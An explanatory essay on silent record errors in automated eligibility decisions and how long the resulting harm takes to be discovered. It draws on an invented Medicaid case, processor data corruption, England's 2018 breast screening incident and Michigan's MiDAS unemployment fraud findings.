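# Silent record errors in automated eligibility decisions, and when the harm is discovered

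## Record errors that raise no alarm, and how to measure the time to discovery

Public bodies use computerised records to decide who receives a benefit, who stays on an electoral roll and who is invited to a medical check. A *silent record error* is a wrong entry, match or rule in such a system that produces a decision without any error message. If the decision refuses, ends or suspends something a person was entitled to, it is a *wrongful exclusion*. Such errors have kept women in England from breast screening and led to false accusations of fraud against unemployed people in Michigan. People often learn of these errors late, sometimes too late to put matters right.

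In an invented case, Anna Reyes, a cleaner aged 58, has public health cover that her state renews once a year. On 1 March the agency's computer compares its list of members with a file of wages from employers. The file includes another Anna Reyes, born on the same day, who earns three times as much. The computer attaches the higher wage to the cleaner's record, finds her above the income limit and ends her cover on 31 March. The letter goes to a flat she left in the autumn. In July a pharmacist tells her that her card no longer works, but her three months to ask the agency to reopen her case ended on 30 June. A technician checking the system would find no fault, because the wage file arrived, the comparison ran and the income limit was correct.

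### How an automated eligibility decision works

A decision like this one starts from a source record, which another body has often collected for another purpose. Employers report wages so that the state can collect tax. A credit bureau keeps addresses so that lenders can find their debtors. An entry may be wrong when a clerk types it, or it may go out of date later, as Anna's address did, and in both cases it looks the same as a correct one.

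The next step is *data matching*, in which the computer compares records from two sources to decide whether they concern the same person, or whether a fact about that person has changed. This is easy if both files carry the same reliable identity number. Otherwise the computer relies on names and birth dates, which different people share more often than one might expect. Take 1,000 people called Maria Garcia whose birth dates fall evenly over sixty years, or about 21,900 days. They form 499,500 pairs, and each pair has a one in 21,900 chance of sharing a full date of birth, so about 23 pairs will share one. A match that attaches a wrong fact to a person is a *false match*. The computer can also miss a match, so that a payslip showing that someone still qualifies never reaches their record.

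A rule then turns the facts into a result. Programmers may have left last year's income limit in place, or tested the income of a whole household where the law looks at each person separately. The result also depends heavily on how the rule handles missing information. In Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, a state must first try to confirm from available data that a member still qualifies, according to the health-policy organisation KFF. If it can, the cover continues without any action by the member. If it can't, the state sends a form, and a member who never returns it can lose cover while still entitled to it. A wrong rule harms everybody in the same position until someone changes it, whereas a wrong source record usually harms one person.

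The computer now changes the person's status, say from "active" to "ended". Sometimes an official approves the change first. This *human sign-off* may mean that somebody read the file, or that somebody approved a list of four thousand names with one click. The pharmacy's system, the hospital's and perhaps another agency's then copy the new status. If the agency later corrects its own record, the correction may not reach the copies.

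After that, the agency owes the person a notice. In SNAP, the American food aid programme, reviewers check cases in which a state refused, ended or suspended a household's aid. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* reports that in fiscal year 2023 states sent no notice in 7% of these cases and a late one in 4%. About 18% of notices were inaccurate and 15% were vague or hard to understand, and a notice could have both faults. Even an accurate notice sent on time can go to an old address, as Anna's did.

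The appeal comes last. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) lists five ways a challenge to an automated decision can fail: the person gets no reason, gets a reason she cannot check, has evidence but nowhere to submit it, reaches a reviewer who follows no stated standard, or wins but the record stays unchanged. If Anna's letter had reached her, she would have read that her income was over the limit. She would have known this was false, but she could hardly have explained the mistake without seeing the other woman's wages, which the letter would not have shown.

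### Silent data corruption: the model from computing

Engineers call the same pattern inside computers *silent data corruption*, meaning that data becomes wrong without the system reporting a fault. The idea is old. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) cites work from 1981 on fault-tolerant computing, a field that used the term "undetected errors". A 2008 study at the storage company NetApp, summarised in *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), followed 1.53 million drives for 41 months and found over 400,000 cases in which stored data no longer matched its checksum, a short number computed from the data to check it later. The disk controller failed to detect 30,000 of these errors, and the system found them only because it routinely reread everything it had stored.

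The term became widely used in 2021, when engineers at Facebook (now Meta) and Google reported that processors, which programmers had trusted to calculate correctly, could fail in the same way. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a Facebook program that unpacked compressed files. The program calculated each file's size before unpacking it and skipped any file of size zero, since an empty file has nothing to unpack. But one core of one processor gave 0 as the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power 53, where the right answer is 156. The same core correctly gave 142 for 1.1 to the power 52. As a result, the program occasionally treated a full file as empty and left it out of the database. The machine's logs showed no errors. The loss was discovered only when another application later looked for the missing files, and several engineering teams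 had to work together to find the machine responsible.

*Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021), a paper from Google, described processor cores where "the only symptom is an erroneous computation", and pointed out that most system software relies on the assumption that a faulty machine stops. Mitra and colleagues estimate that about one in every 1,000 chips in Google's data centres can produce such errors. *TrainSDC* (2026) cites an estimate that these errors could disturb the training of an AI model on the scale of Google's Gemini every week or two.

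The file went missing in much the same way that a person is wrongly excluded. A wrong value enters, a sound rule acts on it, and every later step works correctly from a false premise. The errors also recur. Mitra and colleagues found that defective chips make errors repeatedly, though not on every run, and a careless matching rule will likewise fail each time two people share a name and a birthday.

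The comparison with faulty processors fails in two important ways. First, unlike a file dropped by a program, Anna notices the effect of the error, because she has to pay for her own tablets. But she cannot see the cause, and may suppose that the rules have changed or that she forgot to fill something in. Second, engineers can check a result by running the same calculation on a healthy processor, but the agency cannot recompute where Anna lives or what she earns. It has to ask her or find a better record, and if it asks at the wrong address, it may treat her silence as an answer.

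### The clock, and the arithmetic of harm

Mitra and colleagues use "error detection latency" for the time between an error in a chip and the first observable misbehaviour. It can last billions of clock cycles, which is a matter of seconds. For administrative records, the useful end point comes later, when someone who can do something about the error learns of it. The terms below build on that, and the last column continues Anna's story, in which a clerk looks into her complaint in August and finds the other woman's wages.

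| Term | Meaning | In Anna's case |
|---|---|---|
| Detection latency | Time from the start of an error to the moment when someone able to act on it knows of it | 1 March to 20 August, when the clerk finds the wrong wages |
| Response time | Time from that knowledge to the end of the error | 20 August to 30 September, when the agency changes its matching rule |
| Repair time | Further time that the agency needs to put the affected cases right | 30 September to 31 October, when Anna has cover again |
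| Last useful date | Date after which a correction no longer gives the person what she lost | 30 June, the end of the period for reopening her old cover |
| Reversibility | How far a later correction restores the person's position | Partial: new cover, but no refund for seven months of medicines |

Anna's visit to the pharmacy in July does not end the detection latency, because neither she nor the pharmacist could correct the record. A first telephone call does not end it either if the person who answers treats it as a routine query. The end date is therefore hard for outsiders to determine, and an agency has some incentive to say it learned of the error later than it did.

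Response can take much longer than discovery. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) describe how a new formula in Arkansas cut the hours of home care that disabled people received. One recipient wrote to ask the state to turn the formula off, and no state official could explain the cut. The state abandoned the formula three years later, after a court had ruled against it. Many organisations never repair the harm. Johnson and colleagues studied 40 disputed algorithms, 24 of which their owners had abandoned, and found that in most cases where an algorithm had already been in use, the owner did not review its past decisions. In Arkansas, a settlement paid three plaintiffs $460,000, while hundreds of other people with similar cuts got nothing.

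Whether the harm can be reversed depends on what the person lost. Back pay can restore a missed benefit in full, but it may not undo the effects of the delay, such as unpaid rent. A missed vote or a late cancer diagnosis cannot be undone. Last useful dates also differ in whether they can be moved, since a legislature or a court can extend an appeal period but nobody can rerun an election for one voter.

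From these terms follow two relations. Harm is avoidable only if

*detection latency + response time + repair time < time from the start of the error to the last useful date.*

For Anna the left side comes to eight months and the right side to four. The other relation gives the scale:

*people affected = decisions per month × error rate × months until the error stops.*

Suppose an agency handles 100,000 renewals a month and wrongly ends 2% of them, so 2,000 people a month lose something they are entitled to. Someone at the agency discovers the error at the end of month five, and programmers stop it at the end of month six. By then it has affected 100,000 × 0.02 × 6 = 12,000 people. If the agency tells them only now, and each had three months from the loss to have the case reopened, the 6,000 who lost their entitlement in the first three months are too late. The 2,000 from month four have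 less than a month left.

The number of people who are too late to have their decisions reopened depends on when the agency tells them. If it tells them *T* months after the error began, and the reopening period lasts *w* months, then 2,000 × (*T* − *w*) people are too late, up to the full 12,000. With *T* = 6 and *w* = 3, that gives the 6,000 above. If the agency needs another month to list the people affected, the figure rises to 8,000. If it writes to them at the end of month five, before the programmers have fixed anything, the figure falls to 4,000. The first relation adds the three durations together, which assumes that the agency finishes each task before starting the next, so an agency that starts the repair early can do better than the relation predicts. The time to discovery still matters most. If someone had found the error at the end of month one and stopped it at the end of month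 two, 4,000 people would have lost their entitlement, but all of them would still have had time to get it back.

The error rate needs a stated base. The 2% here is a share of all renewals. If the agency terminated 20,000 of the 100,000 renewals, the 2,000 wrong terminations make up 10% of all terminations. A reviewer would then expect to find ten errors in a random sample of 100 terminations, compared with two in a random sample of 100 renewals.

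### Why exclusions surface differently from overpayments

An agency can find overpayments by checking a random sample of claims, because people who are overpaid are still on its list. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) does this every year. According to DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026), its staff reviewed 13,043 claims for the latest estimates, about 0.05% of the claims in payment on the benefits they measured. If the department has already ended someone's claim by mistake, that claim is no longer in payment and cannot appear in the sample. The National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts 2025 26* (2026) shows that the department's accounts report the results in four categories, three for overpayments and one for underpayments.

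Even sampled claims can be wrongly counted as fraud. If a claimant does not supply the evidence that DWP asks for and the claim ends, the statisticians assume fraud and review the case after four months. Until recently, when such a person returned to Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age, DWP resumed payment without further checks, and the assumed fraud stayed in the figures. DWP now checks returning claimants' evidence and drops the assumption of fraud if the evidence is sound. This change reduced the fraud estimate for the financial year ending in 2025 by £130 million.

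The American food aid programme measures errors both in the aid it pays and in its decisions to refuse, end or suspend aid. The payment error rate, which covers households that received aid, was 10.62% for fiscal year 2025 (USDA, 2026). The USDA Food and Nutrition Service puts the error rate for refusals, endings and suspensions at 44.5% for 2023. More than half of these errors were procedural, such as a missing or unclear letter, but in 17% of cases the decision itself was wrong. For 2025, NCDHHS's *State-Reported Case and Procedural Error Rate Summary* (2026), a table on the website of North Carolina's health department, gives a rate of 38.34%. In the five months from October 2025, state rates ranged from 7% in South Dakota to 83% in Georgia.

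The payment error rate is a share of money and the other rate is a share of decisions, so subtracting one from the other is meaningless. In practice, they differ because the payment error rate carries a penalty. Ballotpedia reports that from fiscal year 2028, a state whose payment error rate exceeds 6% must pay part of the cost of the benefits. Wrongly ending a household's aid does not raise that rate, because it covers only households that received aid. A state trying to lower the rate might ask for more documents more often, and households entitled to aid might lose it as a result.

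Without a sample of refusals and endings, an agency has to rely on complaints, which undercount errors. To complain, a person has to learn of the decision, suspect a mistake and find out where to complain. KFF surveyed 1,227 adults who had Medicaid before April 2023, when states resumed ending people's cover after a three-year pause. Three in ten of those who lost cover found out from a doctor, another provider or a pharmacist. Indira Navas of Miami, whose case KFF Health News reported, learned at a doctor's appointment that her six-year-old son was no longer covered, although his twelve-year-old sister in the same household still was. Of all respondents, 29% did not remember receiving any information about renewal. Of those who lost cover, 40% wrongly believed they could apply again only at certain times of the year.

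By the time of the survey, 47% of those who had lost Medicaid had it back. Some of them had no doubt filled in the forms again. That looks like a new application to an agency, and nothing shows that it corrects an error unless someone compares it with the old file.

Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of the 12,000 people in the example above know that they have lost their entitlement before the error stops, that half of these suspect a mistake, and that 30% of those complain. They would make 1,260 complaints over six months, or 210 a month, spread over many offices that receive thousands of complaints about other things. Even fewer people would go to court. Stewart found that the lack of any reason for the decision was the main obstacle in only 7% of 168 legal disputes over automated decisions, but cautions that this is weak evidence of how common the problem is, because people who never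 learn why they were refused may never sue.

How soon people notice also depends on how often they use the thing they have lost. They notice a missing monthly payment within weeks, and missing health cover when they next fall ill or need a prescription. A voter may be off the roll for two years before finding out at the polling station. A woman who never gets an invitation to a screening test may never notice that it is missing.

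## Breast screening invitations that were never sent, England 2009–2018

In May 2018 the British government announced that an estimated 450,000 women in England had not been sent an invitation to their last breast screening. According to UK Parliament's *Statement* (2018), the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, blamed a "computer algorithm failure" that began in 2009. He said that 309,000 of the women were thought to be still alive and that the failure might have shortened between 135 and 270 lives (transcript in Streetguide's *Breast Cancer Screening*, 2018). In December the Independent Breast Screening Review (2018), a panel Hunt had appointed, found no algorithm failure on that scale. About 5,000 women had missed an invitation that the programme should clearly have sent, and much of the rest of the estimate depended on how one sentence was interpreted.

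### How the programme chose whom to invite

The programme began in 1988 and offers women a breast X-ray every three years. In most regions, mobile units travel a three-year circuit, and staff invite women from one or more GP (family doctor) practices in batches of about a thousand. The computer selects them by year of birth. A woman's first invitation therefore comes in the year she turns 50, 51 or 52, depending on when the unit reaches her practice, and her last in the year she turns 68, 69 or 70. She should get at least seven invitations in all.

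For 25 years there was no national definition of the age range "50 to 70", according to *Internal PHE investigation into the national breast screening incident of 2018* (2018) by Public Health England, the agency that then oversaw the programme. In 2013 a reorganisation divided responsibility among three bodies, and officials wrote a national specification. Its November version required local units to offer women screening at least every 36 months "until they reach the age of 71". The review found no sign that anyone meant to change the policy, and none of the three bodies could say who had approved the sentence. Nobody adjusted the software, and local units went on telling women that routine screening ended at 70.

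Joan and Margaret are invented patients at the same practice. Joan was born on 15 November 1943 and Margaret on 15 January 1944. The mobile unit visits in May 2011 and again in May 2014, when both are 70. Margaret turns 70 in 2014, so the computer invites her. Joan will turn 71 that November, so the computer leaves her out, and her last invitation is in 2011, at 67. Under the 2013 sentence she is owed another, because she has not reached 71 and 36 months have passed. If the unit had kept to the same circuit since 1993, Joan would have had her seven invitations by 2011, and Margaret would get her seventh in 2014. Counting by birthday instead of calendar year would give Joan an eighth.

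### What the algorithm did

The algorithm in Hunt's statement was part of AgeX, an Oxford University trial of whether screening also benefits women aged 47–49 and 71–73. From 2009, software in participating units randomly assigned each batch to include either the younger group or the older one, with about half going to each. Joan would turn 71 in the year of the visit, so she fell into the older group, and the trial gave her an even chance of an invitation she would not otherwise have had.

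Public Health England first suspected the trial because the trial's software interfered with a safeguard. Screening units ran "failsafe" reports that listed women about to go more than three years without screening. In October 2017 the agency issued guidance on using these reports for women up to their 71st birthday. But the trial's software had already suspended the women it left out, and the failsafe could not reinstate them.

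The review found one real fault in the trial's code, which affected a small number of women. The software worked out who was over 70 from a date that staff typed in for the whole batch. If a unit screened a practice in December 2015 and January 2016 and typed in January, the software subtracted 70 from 2016 and treated anyone born before 1946 as belonging to the older trial group. A woman born on 15 December 1945 could then lose her invitation at 69, although she was entitled to it on any reading of the rules. The software supplier, Temenos, had queried the use of this date in 2009. The government's manager for the system told the company to keep it, although it was known that units entered the date in different ways.

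The panel nevertheless concluded that there had been "no large-scale failure to invite women because of a systemic algorithm problem". It considered the main failing to be that nobody had set a precise policy or understood how units had been inviting women for decades. The panel wrote that if the 2013 sentence neither changed the policy nor gave women a legitimate expectation, there had been no incident at all. Public Health England agreed that the trial was not the principal cause, but still described a system failure, which it attributed to a mismatch between two definitions of age.

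In its *Government response to the Independent Breast Screening Review recommendations* (2019), the Department of Health and Social Care kept the upper age limit at 70 years and 364 days and dated the incident from 1 April 2014, when the specification was due to take effect. On that view, the computer's rule became wrong on that date without any change to the computer.

### From 450,000 women to 5,000

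The figure of 450,000 was calculated from annual totals, not from a list of names. Hawkes, in *Breast cancer screening error*, a news analysis for the medical journal *BMJ*, explains that about 350,000 women a year should have received an invitation, and the number sent had fallen short by 50,000 a year for nine years. According to the review, Hunt chose the highest possible figure to avoid leaving anyone out, and it included women who had moved or died. A month later, in *Monday 4th June 2018*, Hunt (2018) lowered the figure after a new analysis of national data.

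| Date in 2018 | Women | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| March | About 206,000 | Public Health England's first estimate for ministers, from data on about 30% of screening centres |
| 2 May | 450,000 | Highest possible figure |
| 4 June | Up to 174,000, of whom up to 130,000 were alive | Analysis of national data |
| December | About 122,000 | Women contacted, less some 74,000 whom the agency had included by mistake |
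| December | About 67,000 | The same list without women whose last invitation came before November 2010 |
| December | About 5,000 | Women who missed an invitation on either reading of the age limit |

According to the review, Hunt announced in June that 195,565 women were affected. In his statement, 195,565 is the number of women contacted, and 174,000 is the number affected.

The fifth row depends on a choice of date. A woman last invited before November 2010 was due her next invitation before the disputed sentence existed, so the panel thought she could not have expected one. The panel estimated that this group included about 55,000 women, and concluded that 129,000 of the 196,000 women contacted (about 65%) had wrongly been told that they might have missed a screening. That share assumes that the sentence bound the programme from November 2013. If the calendar-year rule was right all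 along, 191,000 of the letters (97%) were mistaken.

The 5,000 women missed their invitations because of ordinary errors and delays. Staff had to type the details of each batch into two separate systems and sometimes made mistakes. Some units fell behind their three-year schedule, so some women due at 70 had turned 71 before their batch came up. Other women moved to a practice that the unit had just visited, and nobody acted on the failsafe report. These silent record errors continued for nine years and affected about 550 women a year.

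### Lives shortened, but whose?

David Spiegelhalter, a statistician at Cambridge, checked Hunt's estimate for the *BMJ*. The screening programme's own claim was that it prevents one early death for every 1,400 women screened, and about 70% of women invited attend. That gives

450,000 ÷ 1,400 × 0.7 = 225,

which lies inside the range of 135 to 270. In June Hunt lowered the estimate to fewer than 75, and in December the public health minister, Brine (2018), in *Independent Breast Screening Review*, gave a range of zero to 34. Spiegelhalter's sum, applied to the 67,000 women in the fifth row of the table, comes to 33.5. That may be a coincidence, since the official model was not necessarily his, but it suggests that the estimate fell mainly because the count of women fell. Knowledge of what a missed screening does to a woman had not improved.

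Evidence of screening's benefit comes from trials that compare groups. A 2012 review of the trials, which the panel cites, found about 20% fewer deaths from breast cancer among women invited to screening, or one death prevented for every 235 women invited from the age of 50 for 20 years. The trials cannot identify the woman whose death was prevented, and they do not isolate the effect of a last screening after twenty years of earlier ones. Paul Pharoah, a cancer epidemiologist at Cambridge, told the *BMJ* that the effect of missing that single screening is unknown, which is a good reason for the range to start at zero. The AgeX trial should reduce the uncertainty for women just over 70, and the government expected its results in 2026.

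The missed invitations probably also spared some women harm. Screening finds some cancers that would never have caused trouble, and the 2012 review estimated that about three women are treated for such a cancer for every death prevented. Hawkes reports that as many as 800 of the uninvited women may have avoided needless biopsies and operations, though nobody can identify these women either. In *Breast screening error*, written for the charity Cancer Research UK, Hiom (2018) objected that news reports had presented the estimate of shortened lives as a fact.

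The government promised each affected woman with cancer, or her family, a review of her case. A doctor can establish that a woman missed a scan and how advanced her cancer was at diagnosis, but can often only guess whether the scan would have shown it and whether earlier treatment would have changed the outcome. One woman, diagnosed at her catch-up appointment six years after the missed one, told interviewers that the earlier scan might or might not have found the cancer. Compensation depends on the same questions, and Hawkes warned that claims would not be easy to prove.

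### Why so few women complained

All five ways a challenge can fail in Stewart's list begin with a decision that the person knows about. A woman who was not sent a screening invitation received no refusal, date or reason. To discover the error, she would have had to know the age limit, remember when her last screening was, and notice three years after it that no letter had come.

YouGov surveyed the affected women for the review, and 2,496 replied, about 2% of those invited to take part. Just over half had known the correct age range for screening. Only 345 had realised before the announcement that they had missed an invitation, and only 86 of them had raised it with anyone. About 20 of the 86 got an appointment. Some of the others were told that they were too old or should wait, and some got no reply. One woman who had noticed the gap told an interviewer, "I thought I was over the age limit".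 Her conclusion was sensible, because the standard letter said that women who would be 70 or over in three years' time would not automatically be invited.

The women who replied were not a representative sample, but if all 122,000 had complained at the same rate, there would have been about 4,200 complaints in nine years. If all those complaints had gone to the 78 local screening units, each unit would have received about six a year.

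Managers were no better placed to notice the error. They monitored *coverage*, the share of eligible women screened in the past three years, but the indicator did not define exactly who was eligible at 70. Hawkes calculates that if 450,000 women were affected, an average unit would have seen only a dozen fewer women a week. If 174,000 were affected, the number is about five. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the management of health screening* (2019) found that the oversight arrangements were based on the assumption that everyone eligible had received an invitation. NHS England, which pays for the screening services, told the auditors that omissions on this scale were unlikely to show in national performance data.

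### Who noticed, and how long action took

In 2016 Public Health England introduced a computer system that let it see nationally, for the first time, how old women were when they received their invitations. In March 2017 staff at the City, Sandwell and Walsall unit noticed that the software used the year of birth but not the month, and was leaving out some women before their 71st birthday. They asked Hitachi, which by then maintained the system, to change it. Hitachi replied, correctly, that the software was working as designed. According to Hawkes, the agency later said that Hitachi had called the matter a local issue, while Hitachi said that it had passed on the concerns and the agency had not acted.

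The agency found the problem itself while checking whether nine units had stopped inviting women who were too young. Data that arrived on 4 January 2018 showed that older women were missing, and nine days later the agency declared a national incident. Ministers learned of it in March and were advised to keep it from the public until the health service had prepared extra appointments. Hunt told Parliament that work to stop the failure had finished by 1 April, but the trial software did not switch to exact dates of birth until 27 September.

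By the government's dating, detection latency (the time until someone able to act knew of the error) was three years and nine months. The response took about three months, and catch-up screening ran until about the end of October. If the March 2017 warning counts as discovery, detection latency was three years and the response took about a year. Up to 44,000 of the women in the June figure had died of any cause before anyone could write to them. Women under 72 automatically received a new appointment, while older women could ask for one.

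After the English announcement, Scotland checked its own records and found 1,762 women who had missed a final invitation because units had fallen behind. In England, the government had the failsafe ages written into the software and introduced monthly checks on 35 indicators.

### Unfinished registrations, 2008–2024

Checks on the breast screening system can find women on it who are overdue, but not people whose details never reached it. In March 2025 the public health minister, Ashley Dalton, told Parliament about a group of people who had been missed in this way. According to her statement, in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 11th March 2025* (2025), the error affected patients who had joined a new GP practice. The service that processes registrations sometimes returned a registration to the practice with a query. If the practice did not then complete the registration, the patient's details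 never passed to the screening systems. Surrey & Sussex LMCs, which represent local GPs, point out that practices could not see that this step was missing.

The error had run since 2008 and affected screening for bowel, breast and cervical cancer and for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery. NHS England (2025) put the number of people affected at 5,261. According to Lincolnshire LMC's *Communication regarding GP registration and NHS screening*, they were spread over 2,253 practices, an average of about two at each, which was too few for any practice to see a pattern.

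This time the people affected raised the alarm. Pulse's *More than 2200 GP practices affected by IT issue*, a report in a magazine for GPs, says that a small number of them contacted NHS England in the summer of 2024 because they were due for screening and had heard nothing. The error had therefore gone undetected for about sixteen years, more than four times as long as the breast screening mismatch by the government's dating. A single national data request could reveal the 2018 error because it lay in one rule, whereas the later one consisted of thousands of separate errors in different surgeries. The response was faster, and NHS England had stopped the error by March 2025, at most nine months after the first calls. The Department of Health and Social Care's *NHS Patient Screening Invitations* (2025) promised letters to everyone affected, starting the week of the announcement.

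Because the list of names was short, officials could also count cases instead of modelling the harm. They reported that up to 10 of the people had since been diagnosed with a relevant cancer and that around 10 may have died of one. These counts do not show how many of the cancers screening would have caught in time. NHS North East London's *Action Required*, a notice to practices, describes plans for doctors to review the cases of living people with such a diagnosis, along with any cancers that the catch-up screening finds. NHS England offered that screening to everyone on the list, including people now above the age limit.

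## Automated fraud findings in Michigan's unemployment system, 2013–2015, and the dispute over when the deadline began

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system to accuse tens of thousands of people of benefit fraud, and it later withdrew most of the accusations. Unlike the English screening programme, which sent no letter to the women it left out, the agency issued notices, each allowing 30 days to appeal. But it posted many of them to online accounts that people had stopped using, or mailed them to old addresses. Many people learned of the finding only when the state took their tax refund. When some of them sued, three courts gave three different answers about when the time limit for suing had begun.

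### How a mismatch became a finding of fraud

The agency called the system MiDAS, short for Michigan Integrated Data Automated System. The software company FAST Enterprises built it, and the consulting firm CSG Government Solutions managed the project. Five former claimants later sued both companies, and *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how the system worked.

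MiDAS compared the benefits a person had drawn with the wages that employers had reported. Benefits were paid weekly but wages were reported quarterly, so the system divided each quarterly total by 13 and treated the result as the person's wage in every week, a practice that became known as income spreading. Khadija Cole, one of the five, drew benefits until 28 June 2014. According to the agency's notice, she had earned exactly $733.45 in each of the 13 weeks up to that date, or $9,534.85 in all. MiDAS would have produced the same figures for someone who had no work in April and May and earned the whole sum in June.

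An objection from a former employer could also start a case. Either way, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to answer online or 14 days on paper. If the claimant did not answer, the system recorded that they had intentionally misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same result, even if the claimant added that any mistake was unintentional. Fraud requires intent, and MiDAS had no means of establishing it. The agency had also removed from its older questionnaire the facts behind the suspicion and the warning that failure to reply would count as fraud.

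CSG had advised the agency to average wages when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied usable figures. It had also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. But it had recommended that an examiner review each decision the computer proposed, and the agency did not build the system that way.

People who had chosen electronic correspondence received a general email asking them to check their accounts, and the others received letters. Both were easy to miss because MiDAS was reviewing old claims. Patti Jo Cahoo's benefits ended in June 2013. Her questionnaire came in May 2014 and the fraud finding in May 2015, when she had no reason to check a benefits account. Hyon Pak had answered three paper questionnaires in September 2012, before MiDAS existed. In December 2014 an employee typed his old answers into the system, and about four hours later it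 closed his cases with four findings of fraud.

Staff handled some of the cases, but they followed the same decision rules as the computer, and the records do not always show who decided. An agency witness said that an examiner had made the findings against Kristen Mendyk. But the case history marked each final stage "batch", the label for an automatic step, and the stages followed one another within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

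### Penalties, seizures and thirty days to appeal

A finding of fraud produced two notices and a list of overpayments. The notices had the same title and form number but different contents. The agency demanded repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the alleged overpayment. It claimed that it had overpaid Cahoo by $7,095 and added a penalty of $28,380. It claimed that it had overpaid Cole by $362 a week for 13 weeks, a total of $4,706, and added a penalty of $18,824.

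A claimant had 30 days to appeal to an administrative law judge. The notices did not mention that a late appeal was possible for good cause. After the 30 days, MiDAS sent a demand for payment, then claimed the person's state and federal tax refunds. If these did not cover the debt, the agency could order the person's employer to hand over up to a quarter of their disposable pay. Tax refunds usually arrive in spring, so a person whose fraud finding was issued in July might lose nothing until the following May, about nine months after the appeal period ended.

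Pak said he learned of the findings in 2016, when the state took his refund. Michelle Davison said she learned the same way. The agency had mailed her first finding to an apartment she had left, and the letter came back. She gave the agency her new address in December 2014, but it did not resend the questionnaire.

Some of these accounts are open to doubt. Someone, possibly Pak's wife, opened his online account on the day the findings appeared there, and Cahoo admitted that she had deleted emails from the agency. But the judge accepted that, in general, many claimants had learned of their debts only after the appeal deadline had passed, because of errors in notifying them.

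### What the reviews found

The agency stopped issuing automatic findings in August 2015, 22 months after MiDAS began. By then the television station FOX 17 had been reporting on innocent people with large fines. In April 2016 the state auditor concluded that the agency needed to explain its accusations better, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

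The agency's first review, conducted with the federal Department of Labor, covered 22,427 cases. It found no fraud in 20,965 of them, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). This result is the source of the 93% error rate that news reports often repeat. The review prompted Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, to demand a review of the remaining cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

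The Michigan Talent Investment Agency published the full results in August 2017 in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*. They cover fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 that nobody had appealed.

| How the agency reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85%, or about 34,200 |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44%, or about 9,900 |
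| Total | 62,784 | about 70%, or 44,100 |

A reversal did not always mean that the person had been entitled to the money. In most of the reversed cases, according to the Talent Investment Agency, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to cheat. For them, the error was the accusation and the penalty. A reversal could also mean only that the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency lacked proof. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives reasons for 6,872 reversals in cases that staff had handled. In 72% of them, the finding rested on averaged wages, which the Department of Labor had since disallowed. The agency reversed such a finding unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often did not. In another 7.5%, the agency had evidence in its files that cleared the person,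 but it had arrived after the decision.

The agency may have sent investigators different kinds of cases, so the lower reversal rate for those cases does not measure how much the investigators helped. Even so, a 44% reversal rate is a poor result for human review, though it is less surprising given that staff followed the same rules as the computer.

Only 4,955 cases from the period, about 7% of the total, went through the appeals process. Waiting for people to appeal would have left most of the errors in place. The agency reopened cases whose deadlines had passed, which made corrections possible again for tens of thousands of people. It promised refunds of more than $20.8 million.

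Refunds came too late for some people, including Cahoo, Mendyk and Cole, who had all filed for bankruptcy in 2016. In spring 2017, while the agency was still reviewing old cases, Mendyk and Cole each signed a court settlement admitting the fraud. People who had never received a notice also had trouble reopening their cases. In *Hundreds Still Awaiting Vindication After Being Accused of Unemployment Fraud*, an October 2017 report by the Detroit radio station WDET, one interviewee said that it had taken them over a year to find out what had happened and that the agency was contesting all their requests.

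In a separate federal lawsuit, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had agreed to send fraud findings by mail as well as email and to stop collecting a debt while an appeal was pending, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). Michigan later passed a law against fraud findings based only on mismatches a computer had identified.

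### Three courts and three starting dates

Grant Bauserman drew unemployment benefits until March 2014. That October, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2019), the agency asked him and his former employer, Eaton Aeroquip, about unreported earnings. Both replied that he had not worked there at the time. On 3 December the agency found that he had committed fraud and demanded $19,910. He appealed online the next day and also sent letters, two of which included a statement from Eaton that its one payment to him in 2014 was for work done in 2013. The agency still took his tax refunds in June 2015.

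Bauserman sued on 9 September 2015, on behalf of himself and everyone in the same position. Three weeks later the agency withdrew its findings and then returned his money. Two other men joined the suit in October. Teddy Broe had missed the notices in an online account he no longer used, and the agency had rejected his appeal as late. The agency had also rejected Karl Williams's appeal as late, in a case that began with a finding from 2012, before MiDAS started.

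The men argued that the agency had taken their property without due process of law, meaning fair notice and a chance to be heard, which the Michigan constitution guarantees. Whether they had committed fraud was not at issue. Anyone who sues the state for damage to property must notify the court within six months of "the event giving rise to the cause of action". If they miss that deadline, the state is immune, however strong the claim.

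The claimants said the deadline began when their money was seized. The agency said it began with the fraud notice, or at the latest with the warning that a seizure would follow. The Court of Claims, which hears suits against the state, chose the day the agency withdrew its fraud finding, a date that neither side's argument supported. The Court of Appeals chose the fraud notice, which would have ended the case. In April 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court unanimously chose the seizure.

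| | Bauserman | Broe | Williams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud finding | 3 December 2014 | 15 July 2014 | 22 June 2012 |
| First seizure | June 2015 | May 2015 | 16 May 2014 at the latest |
| Joined the lawsuit | 9 September 2015 | 19 October 2015 | 19 October 2015 |
| Six months from the finding | Too late | Too late | Too late |
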